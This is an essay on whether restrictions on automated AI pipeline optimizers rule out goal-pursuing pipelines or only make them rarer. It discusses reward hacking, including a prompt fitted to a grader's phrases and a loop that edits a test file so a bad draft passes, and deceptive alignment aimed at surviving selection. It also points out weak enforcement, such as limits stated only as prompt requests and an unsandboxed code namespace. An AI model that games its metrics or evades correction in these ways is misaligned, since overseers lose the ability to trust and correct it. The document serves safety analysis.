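# Restricting the search space of automated AI pipeline optimizers

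## Pipelines, the programs that tune them, and the question of exclusion

In AI engineering, a pipeline is a system that does a task in several steps, at least one of which is a call to a large language model. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, gives the example of a coding assistant that retrieves the relevant files, proposes edits, runs the tests, and then uses a checking step to decide whether to revise or stop. Engineers can write and adjust a pipeline by hand, but they increasingly leave the adjusting to a pipeline optimizer, a program that tries variants, scores them and keeps the best.

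Many optimizers can change only part of a pipeline. Some must keep its steps and the connections between them unchanged (a fixed topology). Others can use only modules and tools from a closed list (a whitelist), or must keep each module's inputs and outputs in a declared form (typed signatures). Under the tightest limit, the optimizer can only rewrite text. Designers adopt these limits mostly because a smaller space takes less compute to search and is easier to inspect. The limits might also improve safety if they keep an optimizer from producing a pipeline that pursues goals of its own. The question in what follows is whether they rule out such pipelines or only make them rarer.

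### How an optimizer tunes a pipeline

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) divides an optimizer into a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function. The search space is the set of all pipelines the optimizer can propose. The search algorithm picks which to try next. The evaluation function scores each candidate. This score, called the metric, is commonly accuracy on validation questions but can also include cost, speed or safety.

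An optimizer repeatedly proposes candidates, runs and scores them, and keeps the best. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), a paper on a software-engineering assistant, describes this process for prompts. An outer loop evaluates each candidate prompt on a small batch of labelled examples and carries the best into the next round. The proposer is usually a language model too, and it writes each new variant after reading earlier candidates and their scores.

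An optimizer can keep designs that don't score especially well. When Hu and colleagues ran theirs on small grid puzzles, it went through 25 rounds and stored each new design in an archive with its score. The best pipeline it found had an elaborate feedback mechanism that combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12. None of those ideas had scored especially well when it first appeared.

Yue and colleagues write the aim of the whole exercise as a formula. The optimizer looks for the pipeline with the highest expected value of

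R(τ; x) − λC(τ)

where x is an input, τ is the record of what the pipeline did with it, R is the quality of the result, C is the cost in tokens, money or time, and λ sets how much quality a unit of cost is worth. Unless the designers build something more into R, the route by which a pipeline got to its result affects its rank only through what that route cost. Two routes that cost the same and end in equally good results rank the same, whatever happened along the way.

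### The template and the four restrictions

To state exactly what a restriction freezes, it helps to have a list of everything an optimizer could change. Yue and colleagues supply one. They describe a reusable pipeline, which they call a template, as a tuple (V, E, Φ, Σ, A):

- V is the set of nodes, meaning the steps: a model call, a retrieval, a run of some code, a check.
- E is the set of directed edges, which fix whose output goes to whom.
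- Φ holds the parameters of each node, such as its prompt, its choice of model, the schemas of its tools and the settings of its checks.
- Σ is the scheduling or routing policy, which determines what runs next and when to stop.
- A is the set of admissible activations and edits, the changes to the structure that the pipeline may make for a particular run.

They distinguish the template from the graph that a given run uses, and both from the trace, which is the run's sequence of states, actions, observations and costs. The optimizer edits the template, but any harm happens in the trace. A frozen template can still contain loops and branches. A rule such as "if retrieval fails, retry once" counts as fixed structure if somebody wrote it in beforehand.

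In these terms the four restrictions look like this:

- A fixed topology freezes V, E and Σ, and with them A, since a pipeline that could rewire itself during a run would not have a fixed topology. The optimizer may still tune Φ. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), another survey, uses the label "Fixed Structure" for methods that take the nodes and edges as given and adjust only the parameters of the nodes.
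- A whitelist freezes the catalogue from which nodes and tools may come. The optimizer can repeat, drop or reconnect the listed modules but cannot write a new one.
- Typed signatures freeze the declared inputs and outputs of each module. They also limit E, because an edge can only join an output to an input that accepts its form. If a retrieval module takes a question and returns a list of passages, it must go on doing so under every prompt. What the passages contain is another matter.
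- Text as the only tunable part freezes everything except the prompts, instructions and examples inside Φ. In the experiments of *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), for instance, a prompt optimizer called GEPA edited an agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) while its tools, error handling and control code stayed as they were.

The restrictions overlap, and a designer can impose several at once. Text-only tuning implies a fixed topology, but a whitelist is compatible with free rewiring. At the opposite extreme, a designer can let the optimizer write the pipeline as ordinary program code. Hu and colleagues point out that a search over code can in theory reach any pipeline, since most programming languages can express any computation.

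### From bounded services to a system with a goal

The worry about such searches goes back to Drexler's (2019) argument for building AI out of parts. *Reframing Superintelligence* proposed that a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task, could supply everything people want from a general AI agent without anyone having to build one. Drexler argued that such a collection need not form a single agent, because services can compete or criticise one another and a fixed function cannot negotiate with other services. But he also warned that coupled services might develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors". A pipeline optimizer makes this more of a concern because it chooses compositions of services only by their outcome, whether or not they still behave like a set of services. On a hard task, the highest-scoring composition may be one that optimizes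 as a whole. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about large networks of agents, where a better orchestrator, possibly produced by an automated process, could suddenly turn narrow skills into general ability.

So far this is mostly conjecture. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical group of moderation bots that together shift the political views of a site's users, although each bot only filters content or raises engagement. It reports no known example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. There is firmer evidence for a weaker claim. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an optimizer that selected for coding scores produced a workflow that looked innocuous but was less safe than the one it started from.

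Drexler's counter-argument deserves some weight. Optimizing a system hard for a bounded task tends to remove abilities the task does not need, because they use resources. A race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, and an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path. But this depends on the objective penalizing resource use and side effects, and many pipeline optimizers penalize neither. Yue and colleagues tabulate eleven representative methods for tuning reusable templates, and seven of them have no cost term. The other four account for things like money, efficiency and hardware resources, but not for unintended effects on the world.

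"Optimizes as a whole" needs a tighter definition. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. By the paper's definition, a system is an optimizer only if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it, so behaviour alone can't establish whether a system is an optimizer. Every tuned pipeline is optimized for its metric, but it may not be an optimizer itself.

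Hubinger and colleagues had single neural networks in mind. In a pipeline, the search can be spread over several steps. For example, one model call might list plans, another score them, and a loop return the highest-scoring plan for refinement. Neither call has to be an optimizer by itself. An engineer can read the code that connects the steps, but the network inside each model call remains opaque.

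Many useful pipelines search in this way, so search alone does not make a pipeline goal-pursuing. A goal-pursuing configuration is a pipeline that, as a whole, chooses its actions for their effect on some outcome beyond the output it was asked for. A coding pipeline that tries patches until the tests pass is an optimizer by the standard of Hubinger and colleagues, but it is searching for the patch that somebody requested. It becomes goal-pursuing if it starts to select actions for their effect on something else, such as its own score or its chance of remaining in use.

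### Three grades that look alike in a score table

The mildest failure is metric exploitation, also known as reward hacking, in which the score rises in a way the designers did not intend. No part of the pipeline needs a goal for this to happen, because the optimizer does the searching. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* contains a borderline case. The prompt that GEPA was tuning for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. It gained lessons specific to individual benchmark tasks, with exact file paths and error messages. One lesson for a statistics task lists phrases that the grading script looks for in the output. The statistics software prints those phrases when it runs properly, so an agent that follows the lesson may well be doing the task legitimately, but the search has still fitted part of the prompt to the grader. Designers know about this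 hazard, and the instructions for the prompt optimizer in *KISS Sorcar* include a line in capitals that forbids reward hacking.

Planning toward the metric differs in that the search happens inside the pipeline while it runs. The pipeline compares possible actions by how they would affect the score. The closest match in the literature on single models is in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), which describes systems that value some part of the reward process for the current episode and have no goals beyond it. Part of the mechanism is already standard, since any checking step that sends failed drafts back for revision creates a feedback loop around a score. The loop is working as designed as long as it only improves the draft, but if it edits the test file so that a bad draft passes, it is acting on the score directly and meets the definition of a goal-pursuing configuration.

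The most serious possibility is an objective that outlasts the task. Hubinger and colleagues list an objective that extends across training updates as the first condition for deceptive alignment, in which a system performs well in training only to avoid correction. In their example, an agent runs five times on a small grid, and its trainers can correct it only after the first two runs. The trainers want it to reach corner A, but its own objective is corner B. If it goes to B in training, the trainers' procedure changes its objective, and it reaches B only once in total. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it can reach B in the other three. With a pipeline, the optimizer's edits take the place of the training updates, and the equivalent strategy is to score well in order to survive selection. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes related cases, using "fitness-seekers"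 for systems that pursue reward or influence after selection for its own sake, and "schemers" for those that want that influence as a means to something longer-term. Such an objective also has to be stored between runs. In a pipeline, it could be stored in a memory module, in the weights of the underlying model, or in the prompt, which the optimizer carries over from one round to the next.

A high score does not show whether a pipeline has memorized a trick, runs a loop that plans, or has an objective that outlasts the task. Changing the check without retuning the pipeline can help distinguish the first two. A memorized trick should stop working, whereas a loop that plans should start searching for whatever the new check rewards, provided it can observe the results. Neither outcome is much evidence about an objective that outlasts the task. To test for one, an experimenter would have to compare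 behaviour during selection with behaviour after it ends. Finding no difference would be only weak evidence against such an objective, because the pipeline may have had no way to tell whether selection had ended.

### Exclusion and density

Let S be the search space and B the set of pipelines in S that have some unwanted property. Exclusion means that B is empty. Density is the share of S that B takes up. Prompts can be almost any length, so S is often practically infinite, and a share only makes sense if the pipelines are weighted. The most natural weight is how often the optimizer would propose each pipeline. Density then depends on the optimizer as well as the restriction, so using a stronger language model to write the variants may change the density even under the same restriction.

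Hubinger and colleagues make both kinds of claim. They say that a tabular model, which learns the correct output for every input separately, will never be an optimizer, which is a claim of exclusion. Their other claims are about likelihood. They expect that training is more likely to find an optimizer when the model has more capacity, and they suggest training systems on narrow tasks, citing Drexler's services as an example, to make this less likely. Drexler himself relies on exclusion when he observes that a system cannot perform a task that requires information it does not have.

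All four restrictions exclude something. As Hu and colleagues note, a search that changes only prompts cannot represent an agent with a different workflow, and this needs no experiment to confirm. But the restriction excludes a structure, while the worry is about conduct. To conclude that it also prevents goal pursuit, one must assume that goal pursuit requires a structure the restriction removes. Most of the disagreement about restricted search spaces is over whether that assumption holds when one of the permitted modules is a capable language model.

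The rarity of unwanted configurations is weaker protection than it seems, because an optimizer does not pick at random. Carlsmith points out that most arrangements of car parts do not make a working car, yet engineers still build cars. Pipeline search offers a similar case. *ADIAS* (2026), a paper on automated agent design, warns that useful designs may be extremely sparse among arbitrary changes to a program, but it reports a strong result for a search over unrestricted code on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. How much selection a search needs to reach a rare configuration depends on conditions such as the diversity of the tasks. Rarity helps most when the unwanted property does not improve the score.

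Exclusion and density also require different evidence. Establishing exclusion takes an argument about the whole space, showing that the property requires a certain ingredient and that the specification keeps that ingredient out of every pipeline the optimizer can propose. For example, a proof that no state survives from one run to the next would be one step toward excluding objectives that outlast the task. A single counterexample refutes a claim of exclusion. Sampling can't establish exclusion, but it can bound the density. If n pipelines drawn at random all lack the property, the density is below roughly 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so 3,000 such draws would put it below about one in a thousand but wouldn't show that it is zero.

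Even that bound assumes that the tester recognises a bad pipeline immediately, which is doubtful because the same pipeline can behave differently from one run to the next. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) describes a systematic search through the sequences of actions an agent could take. The search found unsafe behaviour that the usual tests had missed, whether they followed the agent's most likely output at each step or sampled several runs.

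To support a claim that a restriction lowers density, an experimenter would run the same optimizer with and without the restriction, keeping the metric, models and budget the same, and count how often the unwanted property appears among the pipelines it proposes. Counting only the winning pipelines would measure the combined effect of density and selection. That is closer to what a user of the optimizer cares about, but it would not show which of the two the restriction changed.

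## What current optimizers are allowed to change

Before running an optimizer with and without a restriction, an experimenter has to know exactly what the restriction covers. Published optimizers vary a lot in what they are allowed to change. Some can only rewrite a module's instructions, while others can rewrite all the code around the model.

Suppose a company answers customers' messages with a pipeline of four slots. The first slot sorts the message by topic, the second looks up information, the third drafts a reply and the fourth checks the draft. Each slot holds one of five permitted modules. The lookup slot, for instance, might hold a keyword search, a search by meaning, a query to the order database, a search of past tickets or a search of the product manual. If the order of the slots never changes, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible pipelines, few enough for an engineer to run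 every one on some test messages.

### Text inside a fixed program

DSPy is an open-source framework for writing pipelines as Python programs. An engineer declares the inputs and outputs of each module, writes the code that connects the modules, and hands the program to an optimizer. One of DSPy's optimizers is GEPA, the prompt optimizer from the Terminal-Bench experiments.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines the system to be tuned as a tuple (M, C, X, Y), where M is the list of language modules, C is the control flow, and X and Y are the schemas of the overall input and output. Each module is itself a tuple of a prompt, the weights of the underlying model, and its own input and output schemas. GEPA rewrites the prompts but leaves the weights, schemas and control flow unchanged.

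The pipeline can still be complicated. C can call tools, and it can call modules in any order and any number of times. Agrawal and colleagues' definition includes agents and multi-agent systems. If an engineer starts with an agent that browses the web in a loop, GEPA returns the same agent with different instructions.

In each round, GEPA picks a candidate from those that do best on at least one validation example. It then picks a module, normally taking them in turn, and runs the candidate on a small batch of examples (three by default in DSPy). A language model then rewrites the module's prompt after reading the record of the run and the evaluator's feedback, which may include compiler errors or the rubric items that the answer failed. If the score on the batch improves, GEPA adds the new candidate to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set. The restriction applies only to what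 this model can write, so the feedback it reads may still reveal a good deal about how the evaluator works.

In one published example, GEPA rewrote the prompt for a module that writes the second search query in a question-answering pipeline. The original prompt was a single line that told the module to produce a query from a question and a summary. GEPA's version has several headed sections. It explains that the first search usually covers only one entity, and tells the module to work out which broader or related entity could supply the missing facts. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the module should search for the region. An engineer could have put much of this strategy into code or an extra module, but GEPA put it in the prompt and left the topology unchanged.

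For the support pipeline, GEPA would take one of the 625 pipelines as given and rewrite its prompts. Suppose it can change only the drafting prompt, which is 200 tokens long, and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are then 100,000^200 = 10^1000 possible prompts. Almost all of them are gibberish that no optimizer would propose. But even if only one in 10^900 were a sensible instruction, 10^100 would remain, so an optimizer that changes only text still has far too many candidates to test them all.

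Tuning a pipeline with GEPA may also now change more than its prompts. The FAQ on GEPA's website states that it can evolve a whole agent architecture, including the control flow and module structure. GEPA's code repository lists several adapters, which connect the search to different kinds of system. The default adapter tunes a system prompt for single-turn tasks, while another evolves entire DSPy programs, including their signatures. *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee et al., 2026) extends the approach to any text parameter, and in one example on the GEPA blog the text is an entire agent. The same search loop works in all these cases because a program is also text. Limiting an optimizer to text is therefore a real restriction only if the pipeline treats the text as a prompt and never runs it as code.

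### Interchangeable modules

Shang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AgentSquare*, let the optimizer replace whole modules but not the roles they play. Every agent in their space has four parts:

- A planning module takes a task description, with optional feedback, and returns a list of sub-tasks.
- A reasoning module takes a sub-task and returns a solution.
- A tool-use module takes a problem and returns a tool from a predefined pool.
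- A memory module writes observations to a store and retrieves the relevant ones.

The modules are connected in a fixed loop in which the agent plans, works through the sub-tasks, and plans again if it gets stuck. All modules of the same kind have the same interface, so a planner from one published agent can work with the memory module of another. Shang and colleagues took modules from 16 published agents, which gave them 1,050 possible combinations.

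AgentSquare recombines modules from pools, and it also has an operation called module evolution, in which a language model writes new modules and adds them to the pools. Without module evolution, the search would be a good example of a whitelist, like the 625 pipelines in the support example. The paper's introduction describes module evolution as prompt-level optimization, but the method section describes code-level optimization over module sets that include any code with the standard interface.

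The 1,050 combinations are only a starting point, because the optimizer can write new modules without limit. In the support pipeline, one new drafting module would raise the count from 625 to 750. AgentSquare fixes only the set of roles, the loop and the typed signatures, and a signature does not constrain what a module's code does between its input and its output.

### Graphs with typed connections

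If the wiring of the support pipeline can also vary, so that any slot may pass its output to any later slot, there are six possible connections. Each is either present or absent, which gives 2^6 = 64 wirings and 625 × 64 = 40,000 pipelines. Many of these are useless, including the 625 in which no slot is connected to any other.

*MermaidFlow* (2025) describes an optimizer with a restricted search space. The optimizer writes each pipeline as a graph in Mermaid, a text language for drawing diagrams. Every node must have one of the listed types, such as a model call with a given role, a step that writes and runs code, a test, or an ensemble that merges several answers. The optimizer may change a node's attributes, add or delete a node, rewire a connection, replace part of a graph, or swap parts between two graphs.

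Edits that change structure must satisfy type conditions. For instance, a node can be inserted between A and B only if its input type matches A's output type and its output type matches B's input type. If each permitted edit turns a valid graph into another valid graph, then by induction any number of edits will too. A valid graph also cannot contain cycles or disconnected fragments.

The support pipeline shows how much such rules can remove from the search space. We assume that every slot can see the customer's message and that only the checking slot can send a reply.

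- Suppose first that every slot's output must reach the checking slot by some route. Each of the first three slots then has to feed at least one later slot. That leaves 7 × 3 × 1 = 21 wirings, or 13,125 pipelines.
- Suppose also that the checking slot accepts only draft replies. The sorting and lookup slots can then no longer connect to it directly. Three wirings remain, or 1,875 pipelines.

Connectivity and type rules together cut 40,000 pipelines to 1,875, but they don't restrict the prompts. If a single node has a free 200-token prompt, each of those pipelines comes in 10^1000 versions. The optimizer can also add nodes, so a real search would not stay at four slots. The constraints concern whether a graph is well formed, and a well-formed graph can contain any instruction, even though the paper's full title calls the method "safety-constrained".

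### Code between permitted operators

A graph without cycles cannot express "redraft until the check passes". Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, chose ordinary code for the connections because it handles loops and conditions naturally. In their general formulation, a node has a model, a temperature (which sets how random the output is), an output format and a prompt. AFlow fixes the first three. Its search space is the set of all combinations

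(P₁, …, Pₙ, E, O₁, …, Oₙ)

where the P's are prompts, E is the code that connects the nodes, and the O's come from a predefined set of operators. An operator packages a common step, such as generating an answer, reviewing and revising it, or taking a vote among several answers.

Loops make the number of possible support pipelines unlimited, even if the prompts never change, because each cap on the number of redrafts, such as two or three, gives a different program. The connecting code can also do part of the task itself. The prompt for AFlow's proposing model suggests loops, conditional statements, and machine-learning techniques such as decision trees and neural networks.

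Two of the operators allow much more than the list suggests. The Custom operator sends any instruction to a language model. In one pipeline that AFlow found for a set of Python exercises, a Custom call writes extra test cases for a proposed solution, although the list has no operator for writing tests. The Programmer operator gets Python code from a model and runs it, with up to three attempts. In the published listing, this code runs in an empty namespace with a time limit of 180 seconds. Python automatically adds its built-in functions to that namespace, including the one that imports libraries, so the empty namespace does not sandbox the code.

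The cleanest formal statement of a whitelist comes from a related system for mobile-network tasks. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WirelessAgent++*, define their search space as the set of all syntactically valid programs that meet three conditions:

1. "Implement a Workflow class with an asynchronous `__call__` method".
2. "Use only operators from O and tools from the domain library F".
3. Return a pair consisting of the answer, as a string, and the cost of the model calls.

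The required class gives every candidate the same entry point, so the evaluator can run them all the same way. The second condition is the whitelist, and the third is a typed signature for the whole pipeline. The tool library, which stays fixed throughout the search, contains a retriever for 31 telecom formulas, a calculator, a predictor of signal quality and a filter that predicts a user's next position. Tong and colleagues mention letting the optimizer find or compose new tools as a possible extension.

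This boundary is very clear, but the operators inside it are powerful. They again include a Programmer, as well as ToolAgent, a loop in which a language model chooses which tool to call next and when to stop, up to a maximum number of steps. A program can therefore satisfy all three conditions with a single operator call that hands the entire task to an agent. In the best pipeline for one benchmark, a set of university homework problems, ToolAgent writes Python code to recalculate the answer from an earlier step.

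On the two network-management benchmarks, however, the searches moved towards less autonomy. The optimizer first used ToolAgent to find a working sequence of tool calls, then replaced the agent with direct calls to the same tools, with no model making decisions between them. Drexler expects this sort of narrowing from hard optimization on a bounded task, and it happened even though the metric had no cost term.

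### All the code around the model

In Meta Agent Search, the optimizer that Hu and colleagues used for their grid puzzles, the proposing model writes one Python function that takes the task information and returns a response. The model is given a framework of fewer than 100 lines, with basic functions for querying a model and formatting prompts, instead of a list of operators. If the function causes an error, the model gets up to five chances to repair it. The four slots of the support pipeline would exist in this space only if the model wrote them.

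In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) search over harnesses, their term for the code that determines what information to store, retrieve and show to a model. In their experiments, a harness is a single Python file that covers prompts, retrieval, memory and the order of the steps. The model stays frozen. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

The proposer is a coding agent, Claude Code, with access to a file system that holds the code, scores and run records of all earlier candidates. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round. It cannot see results on the test set. Lee and colleagues impose no rule about which earlier harness to start from, and they expect the system to improve automatically as coding agents improve. They also argue that searching over code helps because coding models tend to write coherent algorithms rather than brittle,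 hard-coded solutions. This is a claim about density rather than exclusion, since the space still contains the brittle programs but the proposer is less likely to write them.

In Meta-Harness, a harness may keep state while it works on a task, but that state resets between tasks, so a pipeline cannot use it to carry an objective from one task to the next. Source code and run records still carry over from one round of the search to the next, and the proposer reads both.

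All of these systems leave the model's weights alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFactory*, drop that limit as well. A candidate in their space is a pair (m, w), where w is a workflow written as code and m is a model defined by

m = φ(b, d, h)

Here b is a base model, d is a dataset for fine-tuning, h is a set of training hyperparameters such as the learning rate, and φ is the tuning method. For commercial models that the user cannot fine-tune, d and h are empty. The proposing model drafts a plan, specifies the fine-tuning, and then writes the workflow. The search stops when a candidate meets the targets for accuracy, cost and speed, or when it runs out of rounds.

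AgentFactory shows that the size of a search space is a poor measure of how much it permits. If the support company offers three base models, four datasets and ten training configurations for its drafting module, there are only 120 options, compared with 10^1000 prompts. But each option is a network with new weights, whose behaviour nobody has examined before the search creates it, so a whitelist of base models is little help in predicting what their fine-tuned versions will do.

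### Enforced limits and mere requests

A formal definition of a search space only describes what the designers intend. Whether the optimizer stays inside it depends on how the software handles each proposal.

The most robust way to restrict an optimizer is to give the model that proposes changes no means of breaking the limit, which makes a checker unnecessary. When GEPA tunes prompts, it copies the pipeline and replaces the text in one prompt field. If the proposing model writes Python code or invents a tool, the only effect is that the new prompt contains that code or mentions a tool that doesn't exist.

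GEPA's prompts can still cause a module to violate its typed signature when the pipeline runs. For example, a new instruction may lead the drafting module to return its reply in the wrong format. By default, DSPy gives a failed example a score of zero, and an optional setting passes format failures back to the proposing model as feedback. The optimizer therefore penalizes prompts that cause format errors rather than forbidding them, which works as long as the errors occur on the examples it uses.

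MermaidFlow needs a checker because a language model writes the new graphs and sometimes breaks the rules. A text-matching program first looks for five things:

1. The graph has an entry node and an exit node.
2. Every node lies on a path from the entry to the exit.
3. The entry and exit nodes have the correct class.
4. Every node has a permitted type.
5. Every ensemble node has at least two inputs.

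Mermaid's own compiler then checks the syntax. If a graph fails, the errors go back to the language model, which tries again up to a set number of times.

This enforces more than most pipeline optimizers do, but less than the formal definition requires. None of the five rules compares the output type of one node with the input type of the next, and none checks for cycles. The rules would leave 13,125 of the 40,000 forward-wired support pipelines, whereas the type conditions allow only 1,875. The published pseudocode also returns the last graph when the tries run out, even if that graph failed.

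The larger gap comes after the check, when a language model translates the accepted graph into Python. The pseudocode includes no step between this translation and scoring the result. *MermaidFlow* reports that more than 90 per cent of the translations are valid Python, compared with about 50 per cent of the programs that AFlow writes directly. But a valid program may still differ from the graph, and the check's guarantee does not extend to the program that runs. A compiler with fixed rules for turning each type of node into code would be safer than a language model.

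WirelessAgent++ has a modification check that can reject a proposal before running it. The check blocks exact repeats of changes that have already failed and patterns known to lower the score, but it doesn't look for operators or tools from outside the whitelist. A separate rule-based critic already parses each program and counts its operator calls, so adding a whitelist check would take little extra work. At present, the system only adds the critic's report to the next prompt, and Tong and colleagues describe the report as "guiding, but not constraining" the proposals.

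Meta-Harness validates each candidate program's interface and scores only the candidates that pass. Passing confirms that the evaluator can call the program, the same sort of assurance a typed signature gives.

Many other limits exist only as sentences in the proposing model's instructions:

| Optimizer | Limit stated in the instructions | Check by a program |
|---|---|---|
| AFlow | Graph complexity of at most 10; new prompts only for Custom calls | None in the published pseudocode |
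| *MermaidFlow* | One kind of edit at a time; prompts of at most 100 words; no new operator types | Only for operator types |
| WirelessAgent++ | One detail at a time; at most five changed lines of code | Not among the tests listed for the modification check |
| Meta-Harness | Which files the proposer may modify | Interface validation, which covers a different matter |

A capable model will probably follow most requests like these most of the time, and the searches may go better as a result. But a request only makes some pipelines less likely to come up and removes none from the search space, so it can't support a claim that any pipeline is excluded. This distinction is easy to miss in a paper's main text. Tong and colleagues, for instance, write there that each change "is constrained to modify no more than 5 lines of code", but that constraint is a sentence in the prompt.

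The format of an optimizer's pipelines affects how easily a designer can turn a request into a check. Yue and colleagues point out that the graph structure is implicit in the control flow of code but explicit in a typed graph. A short program can count the nodes in a Mermaid diagram or compare two types. It can also search Python code for forbidden imports, but a simple search will miss some because there are many indirect ways to import a module.

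No such check can cover code that an operator writes while the pipeline runs. If the lookup slot of the support pipeline contains a Programmer module, the module writes its query after a customer's message arrives, so a check completed the week before could not have included that query. The only limits on the query are those of the machine it runs on, such as which files it can open, which network addresses it can reach and whether its database account can change records or only read them.

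## What a restricted pipeline can still compute

A prompt optimizer leaves a pipeline's model, code and wiring unchanged, so the range of behaviour it can produce depends on how much a fixed model can do when only its prompt changes. Theorists have studied which functions a single model can compute when the prompt can be chosen freely.

### A prompt for every program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that a single model can compute every computable function. A function is computable if some program, given enough time and memory, returns the right value for every input. The theorem is about transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer writes one token at a time and reads everything written so far before it writes the next. According to the theorem, there is a finite transformer Γ such that every computable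 function φ has a prompt π_φ for which

readout(generate_Γ(π_φ · tokenize(x))) = φ(x)

for every input x. Here tokenize converts the input into the transformer's alphabet, generate is the text that the transformer writes, and readout picks the answer out of that text. The transformer is the same for every function, and the prompt is the same for every input. Computer scientists call a system with this power Turing-complete, after the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

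The proof uses the prompt as a program and the transformer as its interpreter. The program is written for an imaginary machine with two endless tapes of zeros and ones and a head over one cell of each tape. The machine has seven kinds of instruction: halt, move a head left, move it right, write 0, write 1, jump to another instruction if the cell under the head is 0, and jump if it is 1. The prompt lists the program's instructions in order. The construction needs only 23 different tokens.

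A transformer has no tapes, so after each instruction it records what it did in its chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. It computes each head's position by adding up the recorded moves, then uses the recorded writes to determine what that head would read there.

The method is fairly efficient. If a Turing machine with two tapes takes t steps, the transformer needs a number of tokens proportional to t. With more tapes, it needs at most a number proportional to t log t, so a million-step program might take about 20 million tokens, times a constant. Qiu and colleagues also rule out the trivial explanations that the transformer memorized the functions or that the prompt lists the answers, since the transformer and the prompt are finite but there are infinitely many functions and inputs.

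The theorem is much less informative about ordinary pipelines. Qiu and colleagues constructed Γ for the proof, without training it, and assumed exact arithmetic. Γ can also generate as much text as the computation requires, while a real model has a limited context window. Above all, the theorem only establishes that a suitable prompt exists. It doesn't show which prompts a search would produce, and few optimizers would propose a list of tape instructions.

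### Universality in existing models

Later work showed that trained models can be universal too. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used an old model of computation called a Lag system. It repeatedly reads the first few symbols of a string, adds the symbols that a table of rules gives for them to the end, and deletes some from the front. A Lag system with 2,027 rules can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Schuurmans and colleagues developed a system prompt that made Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly. Every computation in the system is a sequence of these rules, so checking each rule was enough to show that the model can simulate the machine.

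In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) reduced the table to 1,857 rules and found a prompt that made a Llama 4 model follow all of them. They used automated trial and error, with feedback on the rules the model had got wrong. Prompt optimizers work in much the same way, so a search of this kind can find a universal prompt, at least when the score rewards exactly that.

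A model can be universal without being intelligent, however. Lewandowski and colleagues got the same result from untrained networks with random weights, after training a pair of small networks to translate the symbols. Universality therefore matters only for claims that a model cannot perform some computation. Some prompt will make a universal model do anything a computer can do, including search for the plan that best serves some objective, so a designer cannot rule out such a computation merely because the optimizer can change only text.

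The proofs for existing models still assume idealized conditions, in which the model always chooses its most likely next token and the string can grow without limit. A simple loop outside the model moves its context window along the string, and in each call the model writes only one or two symbols before stopping.

### Why the length of reasoning matters

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of successive operations for each token. If it has to answer immediately, a longer input doesn't give it more steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), another survey, reports that such transformers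 cannot evaluate arbitrarily long arithmetic expressions if TC⁰ is smaller than a related class called NC¹, as most theorists believe, but that a transformer that writes intermediate steps can.

A transformer can compute more when it can write more steps. In the table below, the limits for logarithmic and linear numbers of steps come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), and the other rows come from the two surveys.

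| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What transformers can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, by essentially all known results |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| Proportional to n | Every pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize, and some harder problems |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
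| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can decide |

A designer can thus remove universality by forbidding intermediate reasoning or allowing only a little. The resulting limits apply as inputs grow without bound, and a large network can still do a great deal in a single pass over an input of ordinary length. However, *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) notes that models restricted to outputs of constant length systematically do worse on tasks with several steps.

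The limit also has to cover the whole run. Lewandowski and colleagues' model writes at most two symbols per call, yet the system is universal because the loop around the model calls it as many times as the computation needs. Capping the length of each answer therefore does little to limit a pipeline that can keep feeding a module's answers back to it.

### What the topology and the whitelist bound

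A fixed topology limits the number of steps only if every module has a limit too. Suppose the four slots of the customer-support pipeline run once each, in order, and each may write at most 1,000 tokens. A run can then contain at most 4,000 tokens, whatever the prompts are. If the lookup slot instead holds an agent that can call its model any number of times, the run has no upper limit, even though the topology is the same. Capping that slot at 50 calls of at most 1,000 tokens each limits the run to 53,000 tokens.

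That bound limits the amount of sequential work, but 53,000 tokens is enough to compare many plans. A fixed topology is more useful for controlling which slots can act. If only the checking slot can send a message to the customer, no prompt in the other three slots can give them that ability. Those slots can only affect what the checking slot receives.

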